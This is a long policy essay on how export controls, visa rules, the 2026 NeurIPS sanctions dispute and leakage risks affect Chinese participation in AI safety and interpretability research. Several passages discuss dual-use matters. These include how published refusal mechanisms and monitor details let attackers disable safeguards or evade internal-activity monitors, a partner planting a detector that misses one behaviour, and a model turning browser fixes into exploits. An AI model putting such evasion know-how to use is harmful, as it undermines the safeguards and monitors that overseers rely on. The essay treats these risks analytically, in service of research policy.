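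They also don't show how many of those refused were Chinese. The government said in its answer to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* that it doesn't publish decisions by country because the scheme is "country-agnostic". That is only partly accurate, since Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) lists the EU, Switzerland, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as exempt.

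Researchers can lose a place if security checks take too long, even if they are eventually cleared. In 2022 some checks took six months, and applicants risked losing scholarships and doctoral funding. Complaints continued in January 2026, when the MP Wendy Chamberlain sponsored a debate on what she called "serious failings". Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026) reports that delays had stopped a Syrian academic from seeing his dying father.

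According to the government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, the scheme applies only to employers that hold a licence to sponsor students. A London AI company without such a licence could hire a Chinese researcher who has no certificate, while a nearby university would have to wait for one, even though the company may well have the more sensitive models.

### The rise and fall of a control on model weights

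In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced an export control on AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The bureau reasoned that model designs are often public, so the weights are the hard part to reproduce, and that a thief can copy weights instantly. The rule did not cover open-weight models and put no new limits on using closed models over the internet.

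The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, put this at about twice as many as were used to train the most advanced models of the time. The control did not cover closed models that were no better than the best open ones. A company could also build a closed model from an open one without a licence, unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the final model. If the open model had been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the company would have had to add about 6.7 × 10²⁵ to reach that limit, far more than any ordinary interpretability project uses.

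ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes an exemption for foreign staff who were "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company could therefore have worked with the weights, but a Chinese doctoral student at a partner university, particularly a student on a foreign scholarship, might have needed a licence that the bureau would probably have refused.

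Safety was one of the bureau's reasons for the control. It wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. But some of the people who could develop those safeguards are foreign students, so the control might have slowed that work.

The rule did not require compliance until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it remained in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, examined whether the announcement was itself a rule that Congress could review. The law firm Pillsbury read the decision as confirming that a blanket refusal to enforce a rule can itself be a reviewable rule, and advised exporters to keep checking whether the old rule covered their model weights.

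The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the entry for model weights.

The new rule restricts computing power instead. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 760 of the high-end chips of early 2025, by Perkins Coie's conversion. A single academic group would rarely use that much. But the limit appears to apply to the combined use of all such customers at a data centre, so a small Chinese safety group could lose access because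 of the centre's larger clients.

### One student, three projects

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a student visa is doing a doctorate in interpretability at an American university. The student wants to find the internal patterns that make a language model refuse dangerous requests. The table shows how export controls would likely apply in December 2026 to three versions of the project, and to the same student in an EU country.

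| What the student uses | United States | EU country |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | No licence | No licence |
| A company's unpublished weights | Probably no licence, but the weights are subject to the regulations | Probably no licence to use them there |
| Restricted chips | No licence to run experiments; a licence for unpublished chip technology | No EU licence to run experiments; American re-export rules may cover chip technology |

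With an open-weight model, both the material and the results are normally outside the regulations. Weights count as "published" only if the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on, so models whose licences set conditions may not qualify. But the bureau described not requiring export licences for open weights as its general practice, so the risk seems small.

If a company lends the group its unpublished weights, the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover them, because they are not a result of the group's research. Since November they have had no entry of their own on the control list, so they are probably EAR99 and the student can use them. It is also unclear whether weights are technology, software or something else, which matters because the deemed export rule doesn't apply to object code. The company's contract is likely to matter more than these rules, since it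 can exclude the student or give the company a veto over the paper. The student would need a licence to send the weights to a friend at Beihang in any case.

The simplest case is a student who only runs programs on restricted chips. Different rules apply to shipping the same chips to China. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review for some of these exports but keeps a presumption of denial for others. The student would also need a licence to see unpublished information about how to design or make the chips.

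Interpretability researchers seldom need such information, but people working on verification might. Hardware for verifying how much computation a data centre has done may have to be built into the chip, and its designers would need to know how the chip works. Export controls are therefore most likely to obstruct the part of AI safety where Chinese participation is most valuable.

### Why universities go further than the law

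Universities have reasons to be careful. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of giving a Chinese student and an Iranian student access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project. He was sentenced to four years in prison. The case fell under the State Department's weapons rules and had little in common with open research on language models, but university export control staff still remember it. Criminal violations of the Commerce Department's rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

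An office that fears a penalty can most easily resolve a doubtful case by giving the Chinese student a different project. In interpretability the loss may be small, since open-weight models are good enough for many questions. The loss is larger when the question concerns the strongest closed models, which may behave differently from any model the public can download.

Nobody appears to have counted how often universities steer AI safety students towards other topics, and the students may never learn why. Universities can ask the bureau to classify a technology or give an advisory opinion. This would settle some doubtful cases, but a doctoral student may have to choose a project before the answer arrives.

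## The NeurIPS sanctions rule of March 2026

Export control law lets American and Chinese researchers exchange most of what they intend to publish, but they still need somewhere to publish it. AI researchers usually publish at one of a few large conferences, and American non-profit organisations run the most important ones. In March 2026 one of these conferences, NeurIPS, announced that it would reject papers from institutions under US sanctions. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott, and NeurIPS withdrew most of the rule within four days, but one of the Chinese countermeasures was still in force weeks later.

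### Why safety researchers publish at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) dates from 1987. Researchers submit papers for peer review and present the accepted ones in December. Google's paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared there in 2017. An accepted paper helps a young researcher get a job in AI, including in AI safety.

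The 2026 conference has a session of talks on interpretability, which includes one of the best papers that NeurIPS (2026) announced on 8 December. Two networks can solve the same task while organising information differently, and common measures of similarity can miss the difference. In this paper, N. Alex Cayco-Gajic and Arthur Pellegrino developed a measure that compares the networks' internal geometry more directly. NeurIPS also accepted 102 workshops for 2026, which are smaller meetings where people working on one topic can discuss unfinished results.

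The conference depends on a lot of unpaid work. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, submissions rose from just under 9,500 in 2020 to more than 21,500 in 2025. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the dispute, counts more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025 and over 1,600 area chairs, who oversee the reviewing.

Chinese researchers write a large share of NeurIPS papers, but estimates of that share differ. The news magazine The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, a tool that maps the AI industry, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives mainland institutions only 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers. That would hardly be enough to overtake the United States, so either the two counts use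 different methods or one of them is wrong. An estimate attributed to The Economist is that about half of the 2025 papers involved someone with a Chinese academic background, wherever they now work.

### From the handbook to the apology

NeurIPS published its 2026 handbook on Monday 23 March. A new clause said that the NeurIPS Foundation, which is based in California, could not legally provide "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It said the conference therefore could not accept these institutions' papers. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.

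On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), the national society of computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. Guangming Daily reported that the CCF also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the rule stayed.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, condemned the rule on 26 March. It accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, announced she would not review for NeurIPS that year. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory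 in New York, later told The Transmitter that the original policy would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, according to its *Statement* (2026). It redirected the money to Chinese conferences, or to international ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars. It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects.

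NeurIPS reversed the rule later the same day. It apologized, explaining that it had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers.

The CCF's call for a boycott and the protests of individual researchers probably influenced the reversal more than CAST's funding decision, because they came earlier and threatened the supply of reviewers. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, puts the funding decision shortly before the reversal, but according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, the conference had already posted a first, vaguely worded response on 26 March. If the foundation's account of a legal mistake is accurate, it might have corrected the clause without any boycott, though it might have taken longer than four days.

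### Which institutions the first version barred

News reports disagreed about whom the clause excluded. Tang wrote that it applied to those on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), which included about 873 Chinese entities. An AI-generated digest in Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) also names the SDN list and places Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on it. Yicai Global (2026) referred instead to the "entity list", which the Commerce Department maintains.

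The first version was broader than the SDN list. It referred to "sanctioned institutions" without naming a list, and it linked to a tool that searched several. The conference confirmed in its apology that the tool covered more than the law required. Baptista reported that the new policy would have banned papers from any entity under US sanctions, while the previous one applied only to SDNs.

The rule covered Huawei and SMIC because they are on another Treasury list, of companies linked to China's military-industrial complex. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed securities, but the restriction does not cover reviewing their papers. The Wire China also found the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk in the database, and understood the rule to cover the listed organisations' collaborators. A university group that had written a safety paper with a Huawei engineer could therefore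 have had to take the engineer off the paper or publish elsewhere.

| List | What it restricts | Papers from a listed institution at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Almost all dealings, including services | Barred under both versions |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (Treasury) | Trading in the companies' securities | Barred under the first version only |
| Entity List (Commerce) | Sending goods, software and technology without a licence | Probably allowed under both versions |

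The last row is less certain because the first clause also mentioned "trade restrictions", which a cautious reader could have taken to include the Entity List, although the linked tool belonged to the Treasury. Universities such as Beihang are on the Entity List, but according to Caixin's digest, no Chinese university is on the SDN list. The digest is weak evidence because it is wrong about Huawei, but if it is right about the universities, a Beihang student can present a paper at NeurIPS.

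### Why peer review might count as a service

The legal basis for most of these sanctions is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block dealings with foreign people and organisations. When the Treasury puts someone on the SDN list, their assets under American control are frozen, and Americans may not do business with or provide services to them. The Entity List is much narrower because, under current export control law, it does not restrict published research.

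Peer review resembles a service to the author in some ways. Reviewers spend hours looking for mistakes and suggesting improvements, and the author gets a better paper and, if it is accepted, a valuable credential. But reviewers are also supposed to judge the paper for the conference, and they may recommend rejecting it.

The act exempts information and informational materials. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* explains that this exemption covers material that already exists but not services provided during its creation. An American can therefore receive and read a finished paper from a sanctioned institute, but it is less clear whether they may help improve a draft. No court has ruled on whether peer review is a prohibited service.

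The Treasury came close to answering the question in 2004, when it reversed its ruling that journals needed government permission to edit papers by authors in countries under American trade embargoes. The Transmitter reports that the engineering publisher IEEE could then continue to review and copy-edit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. According to Caixin's digest, substantially rewriting or co-authoring a paper could still have been a prohibited service.

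Reviewing a paper from an SDN is probably not always illegal, since the 2004 decision allowed reviewing papers from embargoed Iran. But that decision concerned countries, whereas the SDN list names particular people and organisations, and conferences, unlike journals, also charge registration fees and let authors present in public. In a 2024 settlement, GPE v. OFAC, the Treasury accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at public conferences was not a prohibited service, provided that no money changed hands and nobody gave technical assistance, among other conditions. The settlement was limited to the facts of that case, and a speaker who pays to register might not meet the conditions.

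NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the corrected version of the clause, nevertheless describes reviewing for SDNs as "strictly prohibited", which is more definite than the law appears to be. NeurIPS could face penalties for a mistake, so its caution is understandable, but it could have asked the Treasury. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have stated whether the organisers had sought an exemption.

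### The Huawei precedent of 2019

The dispute closely resembled the one in 2019 over IEEE's short-lived ban on Huawei reviewers, which the CCF had also opposed. In both cases, an American organisation applied a government list to an activity the list did not restrict, and Chinese researchers found out when the organisation published or circulated its instructions.

IEEE, though, could rely on the Commerce Department's clarification, whereas the Treasury gave NeurIPS none in 2026. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* considers the newer solution more fragile because it depends on the foundation's own reading of the law. That is true of the question about peer review, but Huawei's papers are less of a concern. The list that Huawei is on restricts only trade in securities, so the foundation would have to repeat its mistake to exclude them.

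A new sanctions decision is a more realistic danger. If the Treasury moved Huawei to the SDN list, the corrected NeurIPS clause would immediately bar the company's researchers, and the foundation could hardly object.

### What the corrected rule still forbids

After the correction, NeurIPS still refuses papers from SDNs, including sanctioned institutions, and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The rule doesn't define affiliation, so a researcher with a part-time post at a listed institute can't be sure they are eligible. The foundation rewrote the clause to fix a legal error, but the new text wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

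The remaining restriction can affect AI research, although press reports tended to make it sound irrelevant by describing the SDN list as one for terrorists and drug traffickers. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions* describes a case at another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The paper involved was about turning images, text and three-dimensional scans into computer-aided designs. Four reviewers gave it an 8 and one gave it a 6, and in January 2026 the conference accepted it for a talk, which only a few papers receive.

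On 18 April the organisers rejected it after all. They had noticed that the authors said they did the work at a Moscow AI institute, which the Treasury had sanctioned in August 2024. Reviewers had not known this because they assess papers without seeing the authors' names or employers. Machine Heart relies on a social media post for part of this account. It also quotes a Russian researcher who said that sanctions had affected several Russian teams since NeurIPS 2025.

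Anonymous reviewing makes the legal position rather odd, because the organisers learned of the affiliation only after the reviewers had provided any service involved, so the rejection only prevented publication.

Some critics suggested moving conferences or the foundation out of the United States. Moving the meeting alone would not help, since the 2026 conference was already going to Sydney when the clause appeared. Moving the foundation would free it from some American obligations, but the sanctions also bind American citizens and residents, so many reviewers and organisers would still have to decide whether they could work on a sanctioned author's paper.

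### What lasted after the reversal

CAST had not restored its funding or recognition when The Wire China reported on the aftermath in April. Its decision had a narrower effect than some accounts implied. CAST refused to count the papers in applications for its own projects, but it would still recognise their academic influence if the relevant Chinese scientific society had evaluated them fairly. It did not order universities to ignore the papers in hiring or promotion, though its decision may have led some to do so.

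A former NeurIPS area chair from China told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided and had co-authors in several places with different constraints. Both accounts are anonymous and date from the weeks before the May deadline, so some of these researchers may have submitted in the end.

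Nobody appears to have published a count of Chinese submissions or attendance for the December conference, but the available signs suggest that Chinese researchers did not leave altogether. The organising committee still lists members from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes Liu Tie-Yan as the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute. NetEase's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) lists a paper on the theory of compression and prediction, by researchers at a Shenzhen institute and the University of Southern California, among the award runners-up.

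Prominent speakers and prize-winners can't show whether ordinary participation fell, because the programme could look the same even if 500 Chinese groups had stayed away. A comparison with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is a little more informative. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese submissions did not fall after the CCF downgraded that conference, but that visa problems kept Chinese authors from attending. Official disapproval may therefore have discouraged fewer people than the anonymous accounts suggest, though the comparison is not close because NeurIPS was a more political case.

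The CCF's threat to remove NeurIPS from its catalogue seems to have lapsed after the conference changed the rule, as one would expect. *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University list with the 2026 deadlines, puts NeurIPS in the top rank, although it may predate the dispute.

A gradual shift of Chinese safety papers to Chinese conferences could matter more. The former area chair, who helps run a Chinese AI conference, said that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of such conferences about making them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote on social media: "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If good Chinese safety papers start to appear mainly at Chinese conferences, Western researchers will still be able to read many of them, but will review fewer and meet fewer of their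 authors.

### Who had leverage and who paid

The foundation went further than the law required for much the same reason that a university export control office refuses a doubtful project. An organisation can be penalised for breaking sanctions law, but it normally loses nothing by excluding an author it could lawfully include. This time, NeurIPS was about to lose a large number of papers and reviewers. A conference can cope with fewer submissions by accepting fewer papers, but if reviewers leave and the papers keep coming, the remaining reviewers have to do more work or do it less carefully.

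Chinese students rejected by a European university have no comparable way to respond. They apply individually, often without learning why they were rejected, and the university can usually fill the place. The NeurIPS authors could read the rule, knew it affected thousands of people, and had national organisations to speak for them. But they had little say inside the foundation. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* found nobody from a mainland Chinese institution on the foundation's 2025 board.

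CAST aimed its response at the foundation, but it directly hurt Chinese researchers, who lost travel money and credit for their papers. They continued to lose both after NeurIPS had readmitted the companies it had wrongly excluded. Like the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, CAST attached conditions to its money that discourage researchers from lawful exchanges abroad. A Chinese interpretability researcher at an unlisted university was probably eligible for NeurIPS throughout the dispute, and may have lost more from CAST's decision than from the original clause.

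## Whether interpretability and safety research gives away dangerous knowledge

The scholarship bans, visa rules and funding bans in Europe and the United States are partly a response to the fear of knowledge leakage. In AI safety research, that fear justifies turning a scholar away only if four things are true:

- the research produces knowledge that would help a rival's military or AI industry;
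- the rival doesn't have that knowledge already;
- the scholar would take it home;
- a restriction would prevent this.

All four conditions must hold for the same project. Suppose, as an invented example, that each has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. Turning the scholar away then has about a 24 per cent chance of preventing a leak, so a university that refused four such scholars would prevent about one leak on average. That could still be worthwhile if a single leak would do great harm.

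### What a rival could use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the field's techniques "inherently dual-use". Researchers who publish how a model refuses dangerous requests also show attackers which mechanism to disable. Publishing can also weaken monitors of a model's internal activity, because attackers who know which patterns a monitor detects can try to write prompts that don't produce them. The review advises researchers to withhold details that would do more harm than good and to work with developers to fix flaws before publishing them, and it advises developers to combine different safeguards. It treats these dangers as a reason to publish carefully, but not to restrict the research.

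Criminals could use such findings as easily as a foreign army could. A rival's AI industry would care more about findings that make models better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that understanding how models work could lead to more efficient designs, better training and more targeted ways to improve performance. An earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), found that interpretability had historically done little to improve capabilities but listed some recent exceptions.

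One exception came from the study of induction heads, parts of a language model that notice a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as before. Other researchers drew on this discovery to design new kinds of model. Another exception came from the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its computation. If that answer is already good enough, the model can stop early and save computing power. The review also counts scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. That example is doubtful because researchers found those laws mainly by training many models and comparing the results, not by looking inside them.

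All of these findings appeared in public papers, so Chinese companies could read them as soon as American ones could. They are good evidence that interpretability can improve models, but they don't suggest that visiting scholars are needed to spread the improvements.

The military value of robustness research is easier to see. A vision system that still recognises a vehicle in fog, or after someone has painted patterns on it to confuse the software, makes a car safer and a drone more useful. Bucknall and colleagues argue more generally that safety advances can make a system more suitable for deployment. They also mention reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which also made chatbots much more useful.

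Some safety tools could also help with censorship. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI under which companies should be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also lists violations of "core Socialist values" among the main security risks, and requires companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. A tool that detects requests for nerve gas recipes inside a model could probably also detect questions about the Tiananmen protests. Refusing a Chinese student would not prevent this use, because developers anywhere can use a published tool. But researchers planning a joint project should ask their partners what they mean by "safety".

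### How far behind Chinese developers are

It is hard to know whether a rival already has a particular piece of knowledge, but the models that Chinese companies release give some indication. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index to when the open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag of open-weight models is therefore a reasonable guide to how far China is behind.

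Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, including a separate one for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the British government's equivalent.

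| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight with closed models, on private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight with closed models, on public tests | 4–6 months |
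| Semafor, August 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, in hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, in hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | About 3 months |

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A single ranking can also mislead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, which had ranked above a recent Anthropic flagship in a comparison of text models. Six days later, British and American government testers published much less impressive hacking results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best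 American models reached step 28.5. In 41 exercises on flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so 20 times on average.

All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between laboratories may be larger than the gap between their public models.

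The gap may also widen. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, training a model on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. The US government and American AI companies are now clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have long used, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects this to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as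 models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

If these reports are right, Chinese developers mainly lack computing power and access to American models' answers. A doctoral student in interpretability can't supply much of either. The people who build Chinese models also come from some of the same universities as the scholars. CAISI notes that researchers from Tsinghua founded Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. A scholar returning to Tsinghua could pass on what they had learned abroad, but would be joining people who already know how to build such models.

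There may still be knowledge to leak even if the lag is only a few months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If leaked knowledge shortened the lag from six months to five, defenders would lose a sixth of that time. Model scores are also weak evidence about the state of safety research. China's output of safety papers has grown quickly, but nobody appears to have measured how far Chinese interpretability research is behind or ahead of Western work.

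### What a scholar can carry home

Published results are available to any country, whether or not it sends scholars abroad, and export control law mostly exempts them for that reason. Scholars can give their home country something extra only by sharing what they learn or obtain that isn't in the papers.

Unpublished code and findings are the easiest to take, because copying a folder requires little skill. Taking them from most interpretability groups would give only a brief advantage, since the groups publish their results within months and often release their code too. A few months matter much more when the finding is a way to attack something. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, analyzed Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. An unpublished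 way around a chatbot's safeguards could be just as useful until the developer fixes the problem, which is why CISPA's open network was a serious failing.

The weights of a company's best model would be worth far more than any research code, because anyone who copies them has the model. But few university groups hold such weights. A European group that wanted to study the strongest model it could download, and had the computers to run it, would now choose one from Moonshot, a Chinese company. A student from Beijing could have downloaded the same model at home. If a Western company lets a group study a private model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and close the student's account when the project ends.

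Tacit skill is harder to contain. It includes knowing which experiments are worth running, how to tell a discovery from a programming error, and how to keep a large experiment from failing after three days. Papers leave most of this out, so researchers usually learn it by working together. Much of it is useful for building more capable models, and an interpretability researcher with a new doctorate could join an AI company and stop working on safety. This is a realistic way for knowledge to reach Chinese industry through China Scholarship Council (CSC) scholars, because their contracts require them to return to China.

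The benefit to China from one more such person is probably small, though. Its companies have come within months of the frontier, so they must already have many people with these skills. A refused student may also learn much the same at a university in Singapore, or at Tsinghua, although perhaps more slowly or from weaker supervisors. A ban therefore delays the transfer of skill more than it prevents it, and the delay has to be worth losing the student.

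Returned scholars also keep their personal contacts. They know who is working on what, who might answer an informal question, and perhaps who is unhappy at work. This knowledge helps people who want to write a paper together, and it would also help an intelligence service looking for someone to recruit. Turning scholars away prevents both harmless and harmful contacts from forming.

Restricting scholars also leaves open other ways for knowledge to leak. A company can distil an American model through user accounts, without help from doctoral students. Hackers can steal files from abroad, and a disloyal employee can be of any nationality. Closing one route can still be useful, but the benefit is small if little knowledge leaked that way in the first place. A rule that limits who can open unpublished attack code, and removes access when someone leaves, would address the most damaging kind of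 leak regardless of who funded the scholar.

### Four risks of working with a rival

Existing guidance for universities mostly asks who a foreign partner is and whether the subject is sensitive in general. Bucknall and colleagues argue that it pays too little attention to what is particular about a technology. They set out four risks of joint AI safety research:

- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful abilities.
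- It could help a rival catch up, either through the results or through access to knowledge and computers.
- It could reveal other national secrets. Partners who wanted to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, might need to know its weak points.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

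Bucknall and colleagues then consider these risks in four areas where people have proposed or begun international cooperation. "Protocols" are agreed procedures and standards, and "infrastructure" is the shared computers and software researchers use for safety work.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
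| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification carries relatively little risk of giving away dangerous knowledge because it checks claims about a system without improving it. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model would not make the model better. Partners can also agree in advance to check only properties they both already know about. One exception is formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification and could reveal properties its developer didn't know about.

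Verification could still expose secrets, because building checks into hardware may require detailed knowledge of a chip, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. Some proposed devices avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on the particular chip. A dishonest partner could also hide a flaw in the verification software and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

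Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should stop. They could also agree on general standards for protecting model weights while each keeps its own security arrangements secret, as countries already do with encryption standards. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards in their own favour.

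Evaluations are riskier because testers have to draw out a model's best performance. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival that learned a new technique of this kind during joint testing could use it to improve its own models' performance. Tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon may also require knowledge that governments keep secret. Shared infrastructure is risky because computers bought for safety research can also train other models.

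These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover only risks. Protocols get such good ratings partly because the partners exchange little that is new, which may also limit the scientific benefit. The ratings for verification also assume that the partners will avoid its sensitive parts. Bucknall and colleagues recommend narrowing evaluations in the same way, by testing for biased or false answers and leaving out weapons. A carefully chosen evaluation project may therefore be safer than a verification project that involves unpublished chip designs.

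### The same four risks in interpretability

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability. The ratings in the next few paragraphs apply their criteria to it, but are not theirs.

Interpretability research carries a small to moderate risk of advancing AI everywhere. The risk is more than minimal because some new model designs drew on induction heads, but such cases have been uncommon, and most interpretability papers describe a model without suggesting how to build a better one. The risk could grow if companies begin to use interpretability routinely to find out why a training method works.

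The other risks depend heavily on which model the researchers study. If a group uses an open-weight model and publishes its code, the results give a rival little advantage, because everyone gets them at the same time. The group also has few secrets to reveal and gives the visitor no privileged access to anything important, which supports a rating of minimal for revealing secrets. The rating for helping a rival catch up is minimal to moderate, because the rival still gains the skills the visitor acquires.

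Research on a company's unreleased model carries at least a moderate risk of helping a rival. Someone who examines the model's internal activity in detail may learn unpublished details of its design or training. They may also learn how the company's monitors work and how to get past them.

A dishonest partner in joint work on monitors could also contribute a detector that passes every published test but misses one particular kind of behaviour. If developers relied on it, the partner would know about a weakness that nobody else had noticed. Open code and independent testing reduce this risk, as they do with verification. A rating of minimal to moderate seems fair.

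By these criteria, open interpretability research is about as suitable for cooperation as verification, while research on private models has more in common with dangerous-capability evaluations. Neither a scholarship ban nor the 1286 list separates the two, because the ban depends on who funds the student and the list depends on where the partner works. An office applying the criteria would have to ask which model the group uses, who can see unpublished findings, and when the group intends to publish.

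### Why rivals might share safety research

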